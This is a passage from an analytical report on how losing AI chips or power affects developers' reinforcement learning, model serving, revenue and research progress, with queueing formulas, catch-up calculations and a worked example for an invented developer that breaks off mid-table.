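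RL systems often divide their chips into generators, which run the model to produce attempts, and trainers, which update it. Trainers need a tightly connected block of chips, as in pre-training. Generators can work on separate attempts and mainly need regular copies of the updated model, so they can use chips that would be little help in a synchronous run. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system that runs training on reserved chips and part of the generation on rented chips that the provider can take back at any time.

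Adding chips for generation has a limited effect if training becomes the bottleneck. *Spotlight* (2026) tested this with an image model on four reserved chips, where generation and training each took about half of the time. Adding 12 temporary chips made generation four times faster but left training time unchanged. By those figures, four times as many chips made the whole process only 1.6 times faster. The gain would be larger for a language model if generation took up most of its RL time.

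Generators can also use different types of chips. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) assigns generation and training separately across a mix of chips, and *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) matches attempts to generators with different computing power and memory speed. Generation is a form of inference, so Nvidia's H20 could be much more useful here than its H100e rating suggests. Chips that normally serve customers could also help with generation.

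Interruptions can still set training back. *Laminar* (2025) explains that in many existing systems, if one generator fails, the whole job may have to restart from a checkpoint. Any unfinished attempts on the failed machine are lost, and a single attempt at a complex task can take hours. *Laminar* and *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) both describe designs that isolate the failed part so that the rest can continue.

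The two groups of chips also depend on each other. The trainers soon run out of attempts to learn from if the generators stop. The generators can continue for a while without the trainers, but all their attempts come from the same version of the model. *RLAX* (2025) describes a system that discards attempts from versions that are too many updates old. After an interruption, the system has to restore more than the model, including its choice of tasks, the checker's scores and a record of which version produced each attempt. During experiments, its runs lost their chips several times and resumed from checkpoints with no visible change in learning.

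A cut in RL compute can have a bigger effect than the same cut in pre-training. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the success rate:

share of possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here *C* is the RL compute, *C_mid* is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With a hypothetical *B* of 1, a developer that planned to use *C_mid* but lost 30% of it would get 41% of the possible gain instead of 50%. If it had planned to use ten times *C_mid*, losing 30% would reduce its gain only from 91% to 88%.

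*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that many runs stop long before the curve flattens, and that a simpler logarithmic formula fits these runs about as well. In maths, both formulas gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but their predictions were less reliable in coding and planning. A developer that had lost 30% of its RL compute could therefore use the results of its shortened run to estimate fairly well how much the loss had lowered its maths scores, since the planned run would have used only about 1.4 times as much compute. Its estimate for coding would be much rougher.

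## How lost compute changes the running of models

Customers notice lost compute sooner than researchers do. A training run can pause for two weeks and resume from a checkpoint, but most requests to a model need an answer within seconds or minutes. How badly service suffers depends on which chips the developer loses and how busy the remaining chips already were.

### How a model answers a request

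A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once and save their intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that users experience prefill as the wait for the first token and decode as the speed of the text that follows.

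Prefill does many calculations with each piece of data it fetches, so its speed depends on the chip's arithmetic. Decode has to read the model's weights and the cache from memory again for every token, and does little with them each time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes the limit with the roofline model:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × calculations per byte read)

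*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured about 95 calculations per byte in prefill and about 8 in decode for one part of a model. *FengHuang* (2025) reports a roughly hundredfold difference between the stages for the model Qwen3.

H100e measures only peak arithmetic, so it can badly misstate the capacity to serve users. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because its arithmetic is no faster than the H100's, but it reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory, compared with 3.35 trillion. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives a formula for the shortest possible decode step:

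minimum time per token = (size of weights + size of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

With 16 GB of weights and a negligible cache, the memory read for each decode step takes 4.8 milliseconds on an H100 and 3.3 on an H200. Losing 100,000 H200s could therefore remove 43% more of a developer's decode capacity than losing 100,000 H100s, although both losses count as 100,000 H100e. For the H20, which counts as 0.15 H100e but reads memory about 20% faster than an H100, the H100e count understates the lost decode capacity about eightfold.

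Serving many users at once makes arithmetic speed matter more, because the chips can read the weights once and produce a token for everyone. But the chips must also read a separate cache for each user, so memory bandwidth remains a limit however many users share a chip. An analyst who doesn't know the workload could estimate the loss separately from arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, and use the two results as a range.

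### Why a moderate loss can cause long waits

The simplest queueing model has one server and requests that arrive at random. Its load is the rate at which requests arrive divided by the rate at which the server can complete them. *Vesta* (2026) applies this model to a machine serving a language model. The average wait, as a multiple of the average time needed to serve a request, is:

wait = load ÷ (1 − load)

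The table treats a hypothetical fleet as a single server. It runs at 70% load before losing chips, and demand stays the same.

| Capacity lost | Load on the rest | Average wait, in service times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 78% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 87.5% | 7 |
| 25% | 93% | 14 |
| 30% | 100% | grows without limit |

Losing 20% of capacity triples the wait relative to the time it takes to serve a request. The slower fleet also takes 25% longer to serve each request, so the wait in seconds is nearly four times as long.

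A large fleet would have much shorter waits than this, because a request can go to any free machine. If 100 identical machines share one queue and 20 of them fail, the average wait is only about 2% of a service time. Losing 30 still overloads the fleet, so users might notice almost nothing until service suddenly collapses. Real systems fall between these two cases, because it can be better to send a returning user to the machine that already holds the conversation's cache, even if another has a shorter queue. When a machine fails, its caches are usually lost too, and the remaining machines have to repeat that prefill just when they are busiest.

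Memory can also run out before processing time does. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) shows that once the expected workload exceeds the memory available for caches, no scheduling method can stop delays from growing.

An overload can outlast the outage that caused it. Suppose the fleet loses 40% of its capacity for six hours, while requests need 70% of full capacity. Only 60% is working, so a backlog builds up, and by the end of the outage it equals 36 minutes of work for the full fleet. Once every chip is back, new requests still take up 70% of the fleet, so the other 30% needs two hours to clear the backlog. In practice, many users would give up first, or the developer would turn them away.

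### What a developer can cut

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (2026) gives a rule for sizing a fleet:

chips needed = arrival rate ÷ (requests each chip can complete per unit of time × target load)

A developer that was running at 70% load and loses 20% of its chips has to cut its work by 20% to return to that load. It can cut the work in several ways, or delay some of it instead.

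| Response | What it preserves | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | speed and quality for users within the limits | the heaviest users' work |
| Queues | full-quality answers for jobs that can wait | speed |
| Smaller models | speed and the number of users | quality |
| Less reasoning per answer | speed and the same choice of models | accuracy on hard questions |
| Higher prices | revenue, and service for those who will pay | customers with small budgets |
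| Refusing new customers | service to existing ones | growth |
| Delaying releases | capacity for current products | income from the new model |

Rate limits work best when they apply at the busiest times. In 2026 Anthropic lowered its limits during peak hours, and an employee estimated that about 7% of users would reach limits they wouldn't have reached before, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. He advised people to run large background jobs at other times, when they could get the same work done with less strain on the fleet.

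Switching to a smaller model reduces answer quality only slightly when the question is easy. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how ChatGPT's automatic mode chooses a model to suit each question, and how Anthropic made its smaller Sonnet model the default.

Shortening a few long answers can reduce waiting by a surprising amount. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) uses a queueing model in which some requests take longer than others:

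average wait = arrival rate × average of (service time²) ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

Long answers have a large effect on the average wait because it depends on the square of the service time. Suppose nine requests in ten take one second, the tenth takes 11 seconds, and the load is 87.5%. The average wait is then about 23 seconds. If the developer limits reasoning so that the long answers take six seconds, the load falls to 66% and the wait to about three seconds. However, the limit reduces accuracy for the users with the hardest questions, some of whom may be the best customers.

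Developers short of compute serve some customers before others. The Stack reported that after GPT-5 launched in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying ChatGPT users would come first. Businesses using the company's API (its programming interface) would come next, up to the capacity already promised to them. Suppliers of compute also turn customers away. Tunguz quotes Oracle's chief executive as saying in March 2025 that her company was "still waving off customers" or scheduling them for later.

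### Shortages in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month because the company was "out of GPUs", according to its CEO, Sam Altman. He promised that OpenAI would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then give the model to subscribers paying $20 a month (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*, 2025).

The clearest notice of a shortage, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026), reports 86 minutes of errors and slow responses on 21 January 2026. The company had allocated too little compute to that model, and staff fixed the problem by adding serving capacity. They could add it quickly, so the immediate problem was how Anthropic had divided its chips rather than how many it had.

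By April the shortage was more widespread. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that OpenAI had closed its video app Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue. Anthropic had limited free use and raised some prices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

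Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* directly links new chips to better service. The company expected more than 300 MW of capacity within a month, and it raised the API limits for its Opus models and relaxed those on its coding tool. But Anthropic still said in its stock-market filing that customer demand exceeded its available compute, according to Tom's Hardware.

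In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, according to Nick Patience. The survey counted limits that are an ordinary part of each plan as well as capacity caps, so some of these companies could have solved the problem by paying more.

### Telling lost compute from other causes

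These shortages began because demand grew faster than supply, not because of any known loss of chips. Rising demand has the same effect on a queue as lost capacity. A fleet at 70% load reaches 87.5% if it loses a fifth of its capacity or if demand rises by a quarter.

OpenAI's API shows how quickly the load on serving capacity can rise. Customers used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion in late March 2026, 2.5 times as many. At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have roughly doubled its compute over that time. If serving capacity grew at the same rate and each token needed the same compute, the load on that capacity rose by about a quarter. API traffic is only part of OpenAI's inference, and newer models and software may need less compute per token, so the increase could have been smaller.

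Outages are harder to interpret because software faults can cause them too. Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April 2026, according to The Decoder. That means about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud companies typically maintain. Lack of compute may explain some of those hours, but the total doesn't show how many.

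Complaints about worse answers are even weaker evidence of a shortage. Fortune (2026) reports that when users said in early 2026 that Claude had deteriorated, a spokesperson replied that Anthropic does not degrade its models to serve more demand. The company has an obvious interest in denying it, but a software fault or a product change could also make answers worse. Even a new usage limit doesn't prove a shortage. OpenAI restored a five-hour cap for some subscribers in August 2026, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), but it may just have wanted them to buy a more expensive plan.

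The timing of a problem and what fixes it can help show whether a lack of compute caused it. A capacity shortage usually gets worse at busy hours and improves when the developer adds chips. A software fault often begins with an update and ends when engineers reverse that update, regardless of load. To isolate the effect of a disruption, an analyst could compare the affected developer with rivals that kept all their chips but faced similar growth in demand.

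### How poor service affects revenue and research

Forlini (2026) calculates in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic earned a little over $2 for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. That average includes research compute, which brings in no money at first. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers, so it earned almost $7 for each dollar of that compute.

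If Anthropic had lost a tenth of that serving capacity and revenue had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $270 million a month. The loss would probably have been smaller, because a developer can cut its least valuable work first. Anthropic spent up to $640 million on free access over the same period, about a fifth of what it spent on serving all users. By suspending free access, it might have absorbed a loss of nearly 20% of its serving capacity without turning away any paying customers. But it would have lost some future subscribers and some of the user data that helps developers improve their models.

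Customers who leave during a compute shortage may not return when supply recovers. The founder of the software company Retool told the Wall Street Journal that he preferred Anthropic's model but had switched to OpenAI because of outages. Rivals can benefit from such problems quickly. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that daily use of OpenAI's coding tool rose tenfold in less than three months from early August 2026, though it doesn't attribute that growth to shortages at Anthropic.

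A developer can protect its revenue by taking chips from research, but doing so delays or weakens its next model. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A delay would put only part of that revenue at risk, since many customers would keep using the older model if no rival had a better one. Still, Anthropic devotes about two-thirds of its compute spending to research and internal use while turning away demand, which suggests that it expects new models to be worth more than the sales it gives up. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company warns investors in its revised prospectus that having too little compute, or using it for the wrong work, could harm both its training and its service.

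Research now depends on inference. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These are the company's own figures, and research progress may not have grown in proportion to the amount of code. But engineers who rely on Claude would work more slowly without it, so an outage could delay research even if every chip reserved for experiments kept running. Anthropic could give its staff priority over customers, but it doesn't publish how much compute its staff use, so outsiders can't tell how much this would reduce service to customers.

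## How long the effect on AI progress lasts

How far a loss of chips sets a developer back depends on how fast its compute was growing. If a developer's stock of chips triples every year and it loses half of them, it has as much compute as it had 7.6 months earlier. If everything it had planned to add still arrives, it is only two months behind its plan a year after the loss. A 90% loss puts it 25 months behind at once and 3.9 months behind a year later. If instead every planned delivery arrives a year late, the developer falls a year behind and stays there.

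### The arithmetic of catching up

Call the stock just before the loss 1, and suppose it grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the planned stock is g^t. A developer that loses a share *L* at the start but still receives all its planned additions has g^t − L. Its lag is the time since the planned path passed that level:

lag in years = −ln(1 − L ÷ g^t) ÷ ln g

The lag shrinks because the loss stays the same size while the planned stock grows.

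Tripling is an approximation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the installed stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

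| Yearly growth | Half lost: lag at once | A year later | 90% lost: lag at once | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9.1 months | 2.9 months | 30 months | 5.8 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.0 months | 25 months | 3.9 months |
| 3.3-fold | 7.0 months | 1.7 months | 23 months | 3.2 months |
| 4-fold | 6.0 months | 1.2 months | 20 months | 2.2 months |

When compute is growing fast, a developer needs fewer months to make up a given loss. If growth slows in the next few years, the same accident will set the developer back longer than it would today.

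### Temporary and lasting losses

The formula also works for other disruptions if L ÷ g^t is replaced by the share of the planned stock missing on a given date. The lag shrinks only if that share shrinks. The next table assumes growth of 3.3-fold a year. Its first column of lags shows the lag when the loss occurs, when deliveries resume after an interruption, or, in the last row, when growth slows.

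| Disruption | Lag at first | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the stock lost, additions as planned | 7.0 months | 1.7 months | 0.1 months |
| No deliveries for six months, then additions as planned | 6.0 months | 1.5 months | 0.1 months |
| Half the stock lost, and all later additions halved | 7.0 months | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Whole supply path delayed by a year | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
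| Growth falls from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year | 0 | 6 months | 18 months |

The two rows about deliveries show that how long the effect lasts depends heavily on what happens to the factories. A plant that stops for six months and then returns to its original schedule loses six months of output. If the stoppage also delays every later expansion by six months, developers stay six months behind. Losing Taiwan's production would probably both delay expansion and slow it while companies rebuilt. Published estimates of the recovery time run from 20 months to 15 years.

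A developer that loses existing chips might also have to cut its planned additions. With half its compute, it serves fewer customers and may have less money to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for further compute. They also note that developers finance most of their spending from outside investment. A developer could keep to its plan if its investors treat the loss as a one-off. If investors cut its funding in proportion, the temporary loss in the first row becomes the lasting one in the third.

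### When algorithms depend on compute

These lags account only for chips, but developers also improve their algorithms, so the same chips achieve more each year. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, with the lower figure covering only pre-training. If a developer permanently has half the compute it planned, but its algorithms still improve 3-fold a year, its lag in effective compute is about 3.6 months, roughly half the lag in chips.

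That is too optimistic if researchers need chips to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the opposite extreme, in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure. The model starts from two equations:

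time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*C* is training compute, *E* is experimental compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* is an unspecified function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and a higher β means good ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

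If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times that rate. Training and experimental compute have to grow together for the last step:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Here *s* is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model requires *s* to be constant too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With these values, time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute.

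Halving the exponential growth rate of compute therefore halves that of time horizon. For example, compute that had doubled every seven months would now double every 14. A developer in that position falls six months further behind its old path every year, as in the last row of the table.

The model also implies that permanently losing half its compute eventually sets a developer's capability back by seven months, the same as the lag in chips. The capability lag starts at about 3.6 months, because the developer still has the algorithms it has already found, and then grows as running fewer experiments slows the search for new ones. If AI systems do not start to speed up research by themselves, 3.6 months and seven months are therefore reasonable lower and upper figures for the lag from this kind of loss.

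A temporary loss has a much smaller effect. For example, a developer might halve its experiments for six months while its planned compute otherwise grows 3.3-fold a year. If λ and β are both set to 1 for simplicity, its algorithms are about 2.6 months behind when the experiments return to normal, and 0.7 months behind a year later. The developer never makes up the lost experiments, but by then it has run so many others that they matter little.

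The proportional rule does not suit short outages. Whitfill and colleagues say that algorithmic progress adjusts to a new rate of compute growth with a half-life "on the order of months". In their equations, the half-life equals the doubling time of compute if λ is 1 and is longer if λ is smaller. A two-month outage would end before most of the adjustment had happened.

### How good the evidence for the model is

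To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available language models. The models within each family used essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If *s* is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

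A single slope fit the data well, accounting for 91% of the variation within the groups compared, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. That rose to 95% after an adjustment for the ratio of data to model size, which varied because every size of Llama trained on the same data. But the fit used only 30 data points from two model families, and most of the time horizons were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were tested directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than in a normal METR evaluation.

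The line also flattened slightly at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this in their forecast, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

A more basic limitation is that the test holds algorithms fixed. It supports the link between training compute and time horizon but can't show whether fewer experiments would slow the discovery of new algorithms. The evidence for that link is that compute and capability rose together, but staff, spending and data rose at the same time.

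Whitfill and colleagues also test a version of their model in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour as well as compute. With about two-thirds of the weight on labour and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The long-run forecast barely changes because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. Including labour matters much more for a sudden loss of compute. If λ is 1, halving experimental compute slows algorithmic progress immediately by half in the main version, but by only about 20% in the version with labour.

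### The delay from 2029 to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. An AI model with a one-month time horizon would arrive in 2033, four years later than the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

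The slowdown in this example comes from investment plans, not from an accident or a war. A chip shortage would have the same effect if it lowered the growth rate for years, but not if it ended after six months.

Newer data make the 2033 date doubtful. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the longer period that the model uses. In May 2026 METR put one AI model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above that. A working month is about 170 hours, which is fewer than three and a half doublings from 16. Even if time horizons doubled only every six months, they would reach one month by early 2028. That is around the start of the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast, so most of the four-year delay would disappear. Delays to longer or more reliable work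 could remain.

Faster growth in time horizons also casts doubt on the assumption that their relationship with compute is constant. OpenAI's compute has been doubling about every six months, and time horizons have recently grown about twice as fast, whereas in the model the two grow at nearly the same rate. Developers may be getting more out of each unit of compute, for example through reinforcement learning, in which case a slowdown in compute could still slow capability growth in proportion. If the extra growth comes from something that needs few chips, losing compute would slow progress less than the model implies.

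Recent compute plans are harder to interpret. If all 14.8 GW in Anthropic's recent agreements came online by the end of 2028, its power capacity would grow about 2.3-fold a year from the end of 2025, and its compute would grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. These agreements show no sign of a slowdown before 2028, but some of the planned data centres may be delayed or never built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

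### How many ideas need a lot of compute

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives a reason to think algorithmic progress depends less on compute. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers used to develop each one. He estimated that only about half would have been excluded if researchers had been limited to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about the same share if they had been limited to eight H100s.

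Some of the most important ideas took very little compute to develop. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, on one machine with eight chips. By Barnett's figures, that machine was less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although testing them sometimes took a lot of hardware for a short time.

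By comparison, a developer that lost 90% of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would still have the equivalent of 174,000 H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

But counting innovations leaves out most of the work of finding them. Barnett acknowledges several of these gaps. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and his figures often miss the later, larger-scale tests that many innovations needed. His list also leaves out post-training innovations, including those in reinforcement learning, and any that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret.

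The count also treats every innovation as equally valuable. Excluding half of them would do little harm if they were minor, but a great deal if they included the largest gains. Even if all were equally valuable, losing half would matter. If algorithms normally improve 3-fold a year, halving that growth (again in the exponential sense) would reduce it to 1.7-fold. A developer whose chips still arrived on schedule would then fall nearly three months behind in effective compute each year.

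Algorithmic ideas that take little compute to find may still need large models to have their full effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A developer that has to train smaller models could therefore benefit less from the same discoveries.

The caps also don't measure how quickly a developer makes progress. They show whether a team could have run the experiments behind one paper, but a developer tests many ideas at once. With a tenth of its chips, a developer could still run any experiment in Barnett's catalogue, but it would run fewer at a time and take longer to find good ideas.

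Some of the omissions point the other way. Researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, and they might look for different kinds of ideas. Five of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, though developers tend to cite their own work. The compute used to develop new innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, which would still be a tiny part of a leading developer's fleet.

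Barnett's evidence applies better to an outage at a large developer than to a small developer or a country with few chips. It is good evidence that research would continue after a severe loss, but much weaker evidence of how fast it would proceed.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

A developer short of chips could run fewer experiments and put more thought into each. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Economists call them substitutes when it is above one.

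The hypothetical developer in this table loses half its experimental compute. Compute and labour had equal weight in its research before the loss.

| Elasticity | Research effort that remains | Extra labour needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 71% | 100% |
| 0 | 50% | no amount is enough |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, one of which is 2.58. The paper looks at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

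The other estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It comes from counting experiments near the size of the developer's largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not shift towards labour.

The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 look very different, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of research spending. Assuming the wrong ratio would not by itself distort the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but both estimates could be badly off if it changed over time.

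The number of useful experiments a developer can run depends on how small an experiment can be and still predict what will work in a large model. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is good enough, the developer can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but that small experiments may reveal little about the largest ones. They call the evidence mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

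If the extra labour comes from AI systems, it depends on chips too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that loses half its chips may therefore lose half its AI workforce as well as half its experiments. It can move chips from one to the other, but only its human researchers are unaffected by the outage.

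A developer that falls behind also has weaker AI models to help with its research, which could make the lag last longer. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9%, based on a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, a figure the researchers consider very likely too high. Below the 15% threshold, weaker AI help should enlarge the setback but not make it grow indefinitely. However, the productivity gain per point has probably been rising.

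### Catching up after a pause

A developer can also lose research time without losing chips, for instance if a data centre has no power but its equipment is undamaged and new deliveries go into storage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that pauses its research on new capabilities under a regulator's rule. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so it passes later milestones faster once it resumes.

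In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute. A milestone originally due in month *m* arrives in month:

ln(e^(γm) + e^(γz) × (e^(γd) − 1)) ÷ γ

The pause begins in month *z* and lasts *d* months. Research capacity grows at a rate γ of about 0.058 a month, which is half the growth rate of compute.

A 12-month pause at the start delays the first milestone after it by the full 12 months. A milestone planned for month 18 arrives in month 23.2, only 5.2 months late. If the pause begins in month 12, the month-18 milestone is 9.3 months late because less time remains to catch up.

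The rule could also prevent the laboratory from catching up. After a year's pause, the laboratory's compute has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of the planned half, to follow its original path exactly a year late. It can use the other three-eighths to serve customers or do safety research.

None of this applies if the disruption also stops new chips. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the laboratory does. If deliveries stop for the same 12 months and all later deliveries are delayed by 12 months too, the laboratory resumes with no more compute than before and stays 12 months behind. Gan's numbers also describe a scenario based on other people's judgments, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

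Competitors benefit from growing compute too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to pause AI development and estimates that the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years of compliance.

### When the loss reaches released models

Chip production, research and model releases happen on different timescales. In a hypothetical case, a chip plant halts for two months, and a developer plans six months of experiments before its next training run. The run takes three months, based on Chan and colleagues' statement that large runs can take three months or more. Further training and testing take another three months.

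| Months since the halt began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | The plant restarts |
| 4 | The developer first receives fewer chips than planned |
| 4 to 10 | It runs fewer experiments for its next model |
| 10 to 13 | It trains the model on fewer chips than planned |
| 16 | It releases the model |

The first model to show the full effect is released 16 months after the halt begins and 14 months after it ends. Models released in the first year rely mostly on chips and experiments from before the shortage.

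A data centre outage involves no such wait for deliveries, so it can delay a model already in training by weeks. If the developer protects that run by taking chips from experiments, the model comes out on time, but the lost research weakens the next model. On the same assumptions, that model comes out about a year after the outage, when the developer may have already replaced nearly all its missing compute.

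A small lag is also hard to see in release dates. Developers can release a weaker model on schedule or hold back a finished one for commercial or safety reasons. If a company releases a major model every six months, a two-month lag could look like ordinary variation. Analysts would be more likely to detect the loss early from the developer's research compute, or from the number and size of its experiments, but developers rarely publish either.

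A lag of the same length could matter more in future if AI progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues consider a case in which AI systems fully automate AI research and make progress ten times faster within about 18 months. A developer two months behind would then be missing the equivalent of 20 months of progress at today's pace.

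## A full estimate for an invented developer

An invented developer has 1,000,000 H100e and plans to triple its compute every year. It uses 400,000 H100e to serve customers and 600,000 for research, a split somewhere between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its next training run needs 150,000 of the research H100e for three months. A grid restriction then cuts its power by a quarter, and from the same day its new chips start arriving six months late.

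An outsider wouldn't know the first number exactly. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports the median of many estimates sampled from the institute's models, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the range. For Anthropic, those ends are 29% below and 44% above the median. An equally precise estimate for the invented developer would be 1 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 710,000 to 1.44 million.

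The fleet has about 1,156 MW of IT power at 865 H100e per megawatt, Epoch AI's central figure for Anthropic's mix of chips. The restriction takes away 289 MW, or 250,000 H100e. The developer replaces 40% of that with short rentals, which leaves 150,000 H100e missing. The grid operator restores the power steadily over six months, and the developer gives up its rentals at the same pace. The loss is ½ × 6 × 150,000, or 450,000 H100e-months, which equals the size of the planned training run.

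The rentals total 300,000 H100e-months. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells with a capacity of about 280,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, the rentals would cost about $1 billion, though a developer that needs chips in a hurry might pay more.

### Late deliveries as a separate loss

The table lists the two losses separately. The outage column covers only chips the developer had on the first day, and the deliveries column covers only chips that should have arrived since.

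| Month | Planned H100e | Missing from the outage | Missing from late deliveries | Working H100e | Lag in chips |
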